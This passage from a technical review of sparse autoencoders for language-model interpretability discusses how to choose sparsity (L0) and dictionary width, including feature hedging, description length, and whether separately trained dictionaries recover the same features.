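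These errors are also hard to undo. When the researchers started training with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder learned the correct features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. If the right L0 is unknown, it is therefore safer to start too high than too low.

Setting the correct L0 doesn't always let an autoencoder recover the features. Three of the four types of autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered few features even with the true L0 and width.

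### Why the plot rejects the correct dictionary

With 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could build the correct dictionary by hand and compare it with the trained one. They allowed both an average of five active latents and measured mean squared error on 100,000 samples. The error was 2.73 for the trained autoencoder and 4.88 for the correct dictionary. The trained autoencoder had the lower error at every L0 they plotted below the true value. A researcher who found a language model's real features would see higher error in this range and discard them.

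An example from the proof shows how a wrong dictionary can score better than the correct one. Suppose two features are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when active. Feature 1 is active alone on 40% of samples, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The autoencoder can use only one latent at a time.

| | Latent for feature 1 only | Latent that mixes them 0.6 to 0.4 |
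|---|---|---|
| Error when feature 1 is active alone | 0 | 0.31 |
| Error when both are active | 1 | 0.08 |
| Average error over all samples | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The correct latent loses all of feature 2 whenever both features are active. The mixed latent is slightly wrong every time, but its average error is less than half as large.

They also prove a more general theorem. If some inputs have more active features than the autoencoder is allowed active latents, mixing a little of a left-out feature into an active latent lowers the average error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of this error, and training will move away from it.

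The theorem assumes a TopK autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share the same directions and have no bias terms. Under these assumptions, positive mixing always improves reconstruction if the features are ever active together, even if they are uncorrelated or rarely coincide. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The missing bias terms may explain the difference, because a bias can supply each feature's average contribution and leave only departures from that average for the latents to represent. The theorem is good evidence that optimizing reconstruction can push training away from the true features, but it doesn't explain all the experimental results.

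It also implies that matching the average number of active features may not be enough for TopK, which allows the same number of active latents on every input. If an average of 11 features are active, some inputs will have 15, and training a TopK autoencoder with 11 active latents would likewise favor mixing features on those inputs.

### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

If a wrong L0 makes many latents pick up the same features, their directions should become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average similarity between all pairs of latents in a dictionary. With $h$ latents and $\hat d_i$ for the direction of latent $i$, the formula is

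$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(\hat d_i, \hat d_j)\big|$$

Suppose a dictionary has three latents for three features at right angles. The cosine between any two latents is 0, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0. Now suppose each latent also picks up some of a fourth feature, so that their cosines with it are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2. The cosine between two latents is then the product of their cosines with the fourth feature, which gives 0.09, −0.06 and −0.06. The average of their absolute values is 0.07. Without absolute values, the positive and negative cosines would partly cancel.

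The measure needs no labels or list of concepts. A researcher trains autoencoders at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. With the 50 artificial features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to 11 when the researchers fit the features into 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layers of two small open language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. For Llama, the curve had a clear minimum, as it did for the artificial data. For layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, and its minimum was within that range.

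For both models, the elbow just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200. The autoencoders also did best at sparse probing there, across over 100 labelled tasks. At layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the public autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that researchers usually set it too low.

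### How far to trust the measure

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the measure is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding the exact optimum. Part of Gemma's curve is flat, for example, which makes the optimum hard to locate. A single L0 also may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, they found signs that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, and they suspect that this L0 was too high for some and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK when L0 was high.

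A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. A dictionary of random directions would also score low, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The measure is also less reliable if the true features systematically resemble one another. If a model gives "dog" and "golden retriever" similar directions, a correct dictionary should contain two similar latents, which would raise its $c_{\text{dec}}$. This resemblance matters less when comparing L0 values for the same layer, because it would affect every correct dictionary equally.

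The evidence from real models also depends on human concepts. The researchers could check the minimum against the true L0 on artificial data, but for Gemma and Llama they had only the sparse probing tasks. They recommend the elbow instead of the minimum because of where probing performance peaked. If unlabelled features are active more or less often than labelled ones, a different L0 might suit them better.

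This collection of tasks was the most reliable benchmark in Chanin's audit, but its scores barely distinguished similar autoencoder designs. The difference between an L0 of 20 and an L0 of 200 is much larger than the differences between those designs, so the evidence against a very low L0 is stronger than the evidence for exactly 200.

Finding the elbow also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train a separate autoencoder for each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training instead. This worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models, so they had to choose several other settings in place of L0.

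### Splitting and hedging

The correct L0 depends on the dictionary's size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for their 50 artificial features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. A smaller dictionary should generally have a lower L0, so an L0 of 200 won't necessarily suit a dictionary of a different size.

Even at 7.6, the 25 latents still mixed in some of the features that had no latent of their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this problem using an autoencoder with a single latent for two features. Suppose feature 1 is active alone on 30% of samples, and both features are active on another 10%. A latent that points exactly at feature 1 has an average error of 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards feature 2 reduces the error to 0.07. Minimizing reconstruction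 loss therefore encourages this mixing, which the paper calls hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example, because feature 2 is only active when feature 1 is, so the tilted latent doesn't fire any more often.

The kind of mixing again depends on how the features occur together:

- **Independent features.** The latent learned feature 1 correctly. The decoder's bias took up feature 2, with a strength equal to the share of samples on which it was active.
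- **Positively correlated features.** The latent mixed in some of feature 2 when the sparsity penalty was low, but a high enough penalty could prevent this.
- **Negatively correlated features.** The latent mixed in a negative amount of feature 2, and raising the penalty didn't help.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old latent had been representing a feature that now has its own latent, its direction should move away from that feature. They measured how much each old latent's change lay along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They also continued training a copy without the new latents, to control for the effect of extra training.

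In Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. It decreased as dictionaries grew but was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. L0 had a small effect. Any change in this measure beyond chance is treated as hedging, but a general latent might also change direction when a new latent takes over some of its cases and makes it more specific.

Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but tends to make absorption worse. Matryoshka autoencoders face the same trade-off. They reduce absorption by making small inner dictionaries reconstruct the activations on their own, but these dictionaries hedge more because they are narrow. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing how much each inner dictionary counts in the loss, but both problems remained.

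Wider dictionaries also divide features more finely, which is called splitting. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, cites earlier work by Bricken and others that found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Some splitting is useful, since separate latents for P in chemical formulas and P in people's initials might match a distinction the model makes. But if the model has a single feature for the letter, the extra latents are by-products of the dictionary's size.

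No width is clearly right. A wider dictionary reconstructs better, covers more rare features and hedges less, but it also splits and absorbs more features. None of these trends reverses at a known width, and nobody knows how to weigh a missing rare feature against a split common one. Reconstruction error can't settle the choice because it falls as width increases, and Gao and colleagues say that comparing it across widths isn't fair.

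### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest choosing both settings by description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the activations by means of the dictionary. For each active latent, one has to send its strength and say which latent it is. If a strength takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ latents, the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

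Identifying each active latent takes more bits in a wider dictionary, so this measure, unlike reconstruction error, penalizes width. One public GPT-2 autoencoder has an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. With 7 bits for each active latent's strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, an activation takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

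The researchers also consider a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, where only one latent is active at a time. They calculate that it requires 13,993 bits, but they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Adding them, as the formula specifies, gives about 2,006 bits. This is still more than 1,405, so their conclusion that an extremely sparse dictionary is inefficient holds, though by a smaller margin.

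The comparison is valid only between dictionaries with about the same reconstruction error. For example, widening the GPT-2 dictionary from 25,000 latents to 100,000 would increase the bits needed to encode each active latent from 21.6 to 23.6, so the wider dictionary would be more efficient only if it reached the same error with an L0 of 59 or less.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this condition makes the method hard to use, and that the method can't choose an L0 for a fixed width. Changing L0 at a fixed width also changes the error, so the dictionaries are no longer comparable. The researcher also has to decide how much error to accept, and a different tolerance could lead to a different dictionary.

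Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that had the same error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. An autoencoder between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but the experiment has no true features to compare them with.

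Minimizing description length can also discourage some splitting. Suppose features A and B are each active on 20% of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Either dictionary reconstructs the inputs perfectly. The description lengths below include only the bits needed to specify which latents are on, using the best possible code for each latent.

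| | L0 with two latents | L0 with three latents | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (both active on 4% of inputs) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| A and B strongly correlated (both active on 15%) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 1.18 |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, but it shortens the description only when the features are strongly correlated. The true features are A and B in both cases, so when they are strongly correlated, the dictionary that gives the shortest description is the wrong one. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't claim that their latents are the true generating factors. Description length measures how efficient an explanation is, and the features a model uses may not be the most efficient ones.

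The idea is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) already proposed it for choosing the sparsity and size of dictionaries. A recent version, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026), puts a price on each direction in the dictionary during training:

$$\lVert X - DR \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert R \rVert_1 + \sum_k \max_t |r_{kt}|$$

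Here $X$ contains the data, $D$ the dictionary and $R$ the strengths, and $r_{kt}$ is the strength of direction $k$ on example $t$. The last term penalizes each direction's largest strength anywhere in the data, so an unused direction adds no penalty. Training can therefore reduce the number of directions by itself, but someone still has to set $\lambda_1$. The paper applies the method to compressing image and video representations, where a smaller dictionary is useful whether or not it matches a model's features.

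### Estimating L0 from the activations

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start from the length of the activation. If the feature directions are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem says that the activation's squared length equals the sum of the squared strengths. For directions that overlap, they prove that

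$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{1 + \varepsilon(n-1)} \;\le\; \sum_i c_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{1 - \varepsilon(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the largest cosine between any two of them, ignoring its sign. The upper limit makes sense only if $\varepsilon(n-1)$ is below 1. Their GPT-2 dictionaries have 12,288 latents, which would require every cosine to be below 0.00008. That is impossible in 768 dimensions, where the largest cosine among so many directions has to be at least 0.035. In fact, the upper limit can never apply if there are more features than dimensions.

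The approximation can still work because positive and negative overlaps tend to cancel. If 50 features with random directions are active with strength 1 in 768 dimensions, the squared length will usually be within about 5 of 50. But the squared length could be much larger if features that tend to occur together also have similar directions.

Lee and colleagues use this in an encoder called top-AFA. For each input, the encoder adds the strongest latents one by one until their combined length is close to the activation's. For example, if the activation has length 5 and the two strongest latents have strengths 4 and 3, the encoder stops after those two, because $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. The number of active latents can therefore vary between inputs, and nobody has to choose it directly.

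This method reconstructed better than TopK and BatchTopK at two of the three GPT-2 layers the researchers tested. But it needs an extra loss term that penalises a difference between the two lengths, so it replaces one setting with another that matters, the weight on this term. The method worked well with a weight of 1/32 but did worse than standard TopK with other weights, and the researchers can't yet explain why. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that the resulting L0 seems to be much higher than most people consider practical, though they also argue that most people set L0 too low.

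Length also doesn't determine how many features are active. A squared length of 100 could come from 100 features with strength 1 or from four with strength 5. Length doesn't reveal absorption either, because a single latent that represents both "short" and "starts with S" has a strength of 1.41, the same as the combined length of the two separate latents.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an earlier attempt to count the active features more directly. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, they fitted a dictionary to the activations and divided the sum of the latents' strengths by the largest strength. If five latents have strengths 2, 2, 2, 0.1 and 0.1, this measure gives 6.2 / 2, or 3.1, rather than 5, because the weak latents add little to the sum. Deng et al. also tried a similar measure that adds a penalty for reconstruction error.

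On artificial data, both measures were close to the true number of active features when they gave values below about 20, but levelled off beyond that. Simply counting the latents gave too high a number. The measures clearly separated sparse data from several kinds that weren't sparse. Deng and colleagues then applied them to small language models and found that the activations looked sparse at every layer of the BERT models they tested, most of all at the first and last layers. This suggests that the right L0 differs between layers. But if the right L0 for a layer of Gemma is near 200, it is far outside the range where these measures are accurate.

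### Letting the intended use decide

A practitioner can rule out some settings without knowing the true features. A sharp rise in $c_{\text{dec}}$ as L0 falls is a good reason to reject the lower L0 values. Very dense firing is a good reason to reject the highest ones, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions. Very narrow dictionaries are a poor choice where hedging is severe, as it was for Gemma at 4,096 latents and below. These checks can still leave a wide range of L0 values and no upper limit on width.

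Within that range, the best setting depends on what the dictionary is for. With GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens but improved their scores on labelled concepts. It also meant that removing a single latent affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens. These trends held until L0 got close to the number of dimensions. Someone who wants latents that are easy to describe might therefore choose a lower L0 than someone who wants to detect concepts.

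Steering (changing a model's behaviour by turning latents up or down) is a reason to avoid a low L0. If a latent mixes several features, turning it up activates all of them at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this can produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. A negative amount of a feature may also have no meaning in the model.

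More than one sparsity level can be right for a single task. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to adjust for things in a text that could distort an estimate of cause and effect. It tests 8, 16, 32 and 64 active latents out of 128. Fewer active latents generally made the estimates more accurate and allowed more of the data to be kept. More active latents improved coverage, which is how often the confidence interval contains the true effect. The paper advises users to decide which of these matters most and set the sparsity accordingly.

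*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) makes such a priority explicit. It adds a sparsity penalty to TopK autoencoders for images. To set the penalty's strength, the researchers consider only values at which the autoencoder reconstructs at least as well as it does without the penalty. From these, they pick the value whose latents score highest for responding to a single concept. The rule is clear and repeatable, but it depends on how well the score measures what the user wants, and researchers must still choose the number of active latents and the width themselves.

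A researcher who wants to detect a known concept can use labelled examples to choose the sparsity and dictionary size, and it doesn't matter much whether the rest of the dictionary is right. The choice is harder when looking for unknown features, because there is nothing to test the settings on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think $c_{\text{dec}}$ is most useful in such cases, for example with models of biology or chemistry that have no labelled benchmarks. It may then be the only practical way to tell whether L0 is too low. The researcher still has to choose the width, which determines how rare a feature can be before the dictionary is likely to miss it.

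## Whether a single correct set of features exists

If each layer of a language model had one correct dictionary, choosing a width and an L0 would be a search for the right answer, but there may be no such dictionary. Nobody has a list of the true features, possibly because they exist but haven't been found, in which case better methods might find them. It is also possible that several decompositions describe the model equally well and none of them is the true one. No method could then identify a correct dictionary.

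*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of Apollo Research's blue square example with two plausible dictionaries. The data has three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents, two of which are active at a time, while a dictionary with one latent for each combination has nine, with only one active at a time. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

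The six-latent dictionary is right if the later layers use colour and shape separately. But if both dictionaries describe equally well what those layers do, there may be no fact about which is right. Researchers can't easily tell which case they are in, but they can repeat the training and check whether they get the same dictionary each time.

### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

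Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

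The threshold is fairly lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. But a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to describe, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose description scored 0.87 at predicting when it fires. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine of 0.10 with it and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss something that another run finds.

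Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. On GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders with the usual sparsity penalty shared more latents than TopK ones. This may be why earlier reports were more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds.

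### Measuring agreement between runs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well separate runs agree. Their measure is the direction match that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use on artificial data, with a second run in place of the true features. With $n$ latents in each dictionary, $a_i$ and $a'_j$ for their directions, and $\pi$ for a way of pairing them, the formula is

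$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents reached a consistency score of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that high consistency is achievable, despite the pessimism that Paulo and Belrose's results encouraged.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 70% of pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.38, the average would be 0.80, but 30% of the latents would have no good match. Paulo and Belrose also used a dictionary twice as wide and required the encoders to agree, while Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

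Agreement was much higher for latents that fired often. Latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

The largest of these studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent, it counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8%, where it levelled off after 10 billion tokens.

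The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and its variant BatchTopK were, and they attribute the lower score of ordinary ReLU autoencoders to latents that rarely fire. But Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found ReLU more stable. In one ReLU version, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, though it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar L0.

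Two runs can also learn the same directions but differ in when each direction is active. For example, a dictionary could have four unit directions in a plane, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. An activation of length 1 at 45 degrees can be written as 0.71 times the sum of the outer two directions or 0.52 times the sum of the inner two. Both descriptions are exact, apart from rounding, and use two latents, so two encoders with the same dictionary could activate different latents for the same input.

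Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this can happen in general and measured it on Pythia-160M. For TopK autoencoders with 40 active latents, the directions matched between runs had an average cosine of 0.81, but the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either. If each run activates 40 latents on an input, about 23 of them are active in both.

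### Stitching dictionaries and splitting latents

Comparing runs of different widths provides another test. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no units are missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by "stitching" dictionaries for GPT-2, which meant inserting a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. The error fell if the latent added something the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if it duplicated something already represented there.

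Whether adding a latent reduced the error depended mostly on how closely it resembled an existing one. Latents whose highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and Leask and colleagues call these novel. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

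The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, which isn't surprising with only one latent per dimension. Each increase in dictionary size up to 12,288 latents gave the same result, so the researchers had no sign that the list of features was nearly complete.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" approximated each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 dictionary using about four of its own 2,304 directions. It explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts that included science, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E.

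The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size. This fits the colour and shape example, in which a wider dictionary combines what a narrower one keeps separate.

The stitching result is more convincing than the meta-SAE result. A language model might have a real unit for Einstein whose direction is close to those for scientists and Germans, because similar concepts require similar predictions. The meta-SAE would still find those parts, even if later layers used Einstein as a whole. The parts also leave 45% of the variance unexplained, some of which could be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete dictionary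 of atomic features, but say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

### When a sparse description is unique

Mathematicians studied this question long before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. The simplest version is whether, for a given dictionary, an activation can be a sum of $k$ dictionary directions in more than one way.

The answer depends on the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent (meaning that one is a weighted sum of the others). If two different sums of $k$ directions gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. That is impossible if the spark is larger than $2k$. A description with $k$ active latents is therefore unique if

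$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spark}(D)$$

In one of their artificial tests, Song and colleagues used 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with three latents active at a time. Any eight of these directions are independent and any nine are dependent, so the spark is 9 and descriptions with up to four active latents are unique.

A few directions can weaken the uniqueness guarantee for the whole dictionary. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so if the directions for the seven days of the week lie on a flat circle, the dictionary's spark is at most 3. Uniqueness is then guaranteed only when a single latent is active.

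Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that one can use the largest cosine between any two directions, $\mu$, instead. The description is unique if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.035, so even the best possible dictionary of that size guarantees unique descriptions only up to 14 active latents, fewer than autoencoders typically use. Their descriptions may still be unique, because the bound allows for the worst combination of latents, which may never occur in practice.

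### What the recovery theorems assume

An autoencoder also has to learn the dictionary, which requires stronger conditions. Song and colleagues adapt an older theorem about two dictionaries that each meet the spark condition and reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ active latents. If the data include a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of latents, the dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their directions.

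For 16 latents with three active, the formula gives 940,800 examples. With only 50,000, TopK still matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. So the theorem requires more examples than necessary, at least in small cases. For 16,384 latents with 32 active, it requires about $10^{200}$ examples, so it can't explain why real runs agree.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that true features exist and ask when an autoencoder recovers them. In one of their examples, two features with opposite directions are active together, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The features mostly cancel, so the autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact and the solution unique as features become so rare that hardly any two are active together.

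Their proof also requires that no two features have a positive cosine similarity. In 768 dimensions, at most 1,536 directions can satisfy this, and most dictionaries have more latents than that.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) study what a training method finds, rather than the best possible solution. Their method adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires sometimes but not too often. They prove that it recovers all the features if each data point is a sum of a few features, none with negative strength, and several further conditions hold. They also ran an extended version on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and report that it produced more consistent latents than other methods. That supports the method's stability, but the proof covers only data from their statistical model.

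Nelson and colleagues come closest to conditions that researchers can measure. For a vector of latent strengths $z$ and a dictionary $D$, they require

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\lVert z\rVert^2$$

where a small $\delta$ means that the latents involved are nearly at right angles. For two latents with a cosine of 0.3, $\delta$ is 0.3. Older theorems require this for every possible combination of latents, but Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations drawn from any two inputs in the data. If two autoencoders meet the condition, have a low reconstruction error everywhere and see sufficiently varied combinations of latents, their dictionaries and firings must nearly match. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

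None of these sets of assumptions clearly holds for a language model.

| Assumption | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Activations are exact sparse sums of fixed directions (Song, Cui, Chen and their colleagues) | Unsettled. Circular features and dense reconstruction error count against it. |
| Reconstruction is perfect or nearly so (Song, Nelson and their colleagues) | It isn't yet. Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK autoencoders left 11% of the variance unexplained. |
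| Hardly any two features are active together (Cui and colleagues) | Unlikely, given that the elbow in L0 for Gemma and Llama was about 200. |
| Latents that fire on the same or paired inputs are nearly at right angles (Nelson and colleagues) | Partly checked. The average squared deviation was 0.18 for TopK on Pythia-160M, compared with about 0.10 for random directions. |
| No two features always occur together (Nelson and colleagues) | Researchers can count this for latents, but not for features they haven't found. |

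In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, the firings from separate runs of their full method agreed almost perfectly (0.997, compared with 0.11 for TopK). On Pythia-160M, the same method had the lowest reconstruction error of the four tested, but its runs agreed slightly less than those of TopK. They suspect that separate runs get stuck in different solutions, so the theorem's conditions may be reachable in principle but not with current training.

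*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops the assumption that data come from sparse features and studies what the best dictionary looks like for data in general. This approach suits language models better, but a theorem about the best dictionary doesn't guarantee that its latents are the model's features.

### What agreement between runs can prove

Agreement is some evidence because it isn't automatic. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, so agreement distinguishes trained models from random ones, which autointerp may not do. Removing stable latents also damaged the trained model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The fourfold ratio roughly compensates for unstable latents firing less often.

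But runs can agree on a wrong answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if two features are at right angles and always have equal strength, every run could learn one latent halfway between them, and the runs would agree perfectly. The latent's cosine with each true feature would be 0.71, just high enough to count as a match under the usual threshold.

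The same applies to any error that lowers the loss, such as absorption or the mixing that a low L0 causes. These errors don't depend on an unlucky initialization, so retraining would mostly reproduce them.

This makes it risky to choose L0 by agreement. Song and colleagues argue that agreement falls when L0 is too high or too low, so the L0 where it peaks could be the right one. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 steadily lowered stability, and Paulo and Belrose saw a similar trend on Pythia. If the right L0 for some layers is in the hundreds, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest, choosing the most stable setting within the usual range would tend to give an L0 that is too low.

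Disagreement between dictionaries is also ambiguous, because two narrow dictionaries could each contain only true features and still differ if each has room for a different selection. Rare features are the most likely to appear in one dictionary but not the other, so discarding every latent that fails to reappear could remove the features that are hardest to find.

Too many latents can also lower agreement between runs without harming the match with the true features. Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 latents for 80 true features. Its match with the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The first score is calculated from only the best 80 latents, while the second includes all 160.

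Some true features may be unstable from one training run to the next, however long the training lasts. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Every run also found the plane, but the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same points in a plane.

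Gerasimov and colleagues think something similar explains many unstable latents in GPT-2. The unstable latents from one run span a space that fits those from another run well. However, this space is much larger than a plane, with an effective size of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Even a random space of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so the overlap is less striking than in the artificial example. They also say their evidence doesn't show that every unstable latent arises this way.

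Even if several descriptions fit the activations equally well, the model may still have features of its own, because its later layers may use the features in only one of those descriptions. In the plane example, the later layers might use 20 particular directions, and changing the activations along each candidate direction could reveal which ones. If the later layers respond in the same way to many different sets of directions, then the plane is the better unit and no single set of 20 directions is correct.

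### Different decompositions for different uses

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, researchers look for useful ways to divide the activations into categories, which they can divide again if they need more detail. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary widths and keeping the one that suits the task.

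The Einstein latent shows why the best decomposition might depend on the task, and why a user can choose one without deciding which dictionary is the true one. To detect mentions of Einstein, a user needs a single latent that fires on them, but to make the model treat him as French, the user needs to change the German part without changing the scientist part.

Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if it is stable. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret the latents again after every training run, and nobody can easily check an explanation that refers to latents from somebody else's dictionary. They accept exploratory work with a single run, but want researchers to support claims about causes or safety with measured consistency. This is compatible with the pragmatic view, since one can ask for a reproducible tool without believing that its features are the only correct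 ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the latents from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly from there. It had nearly the same explained variance.

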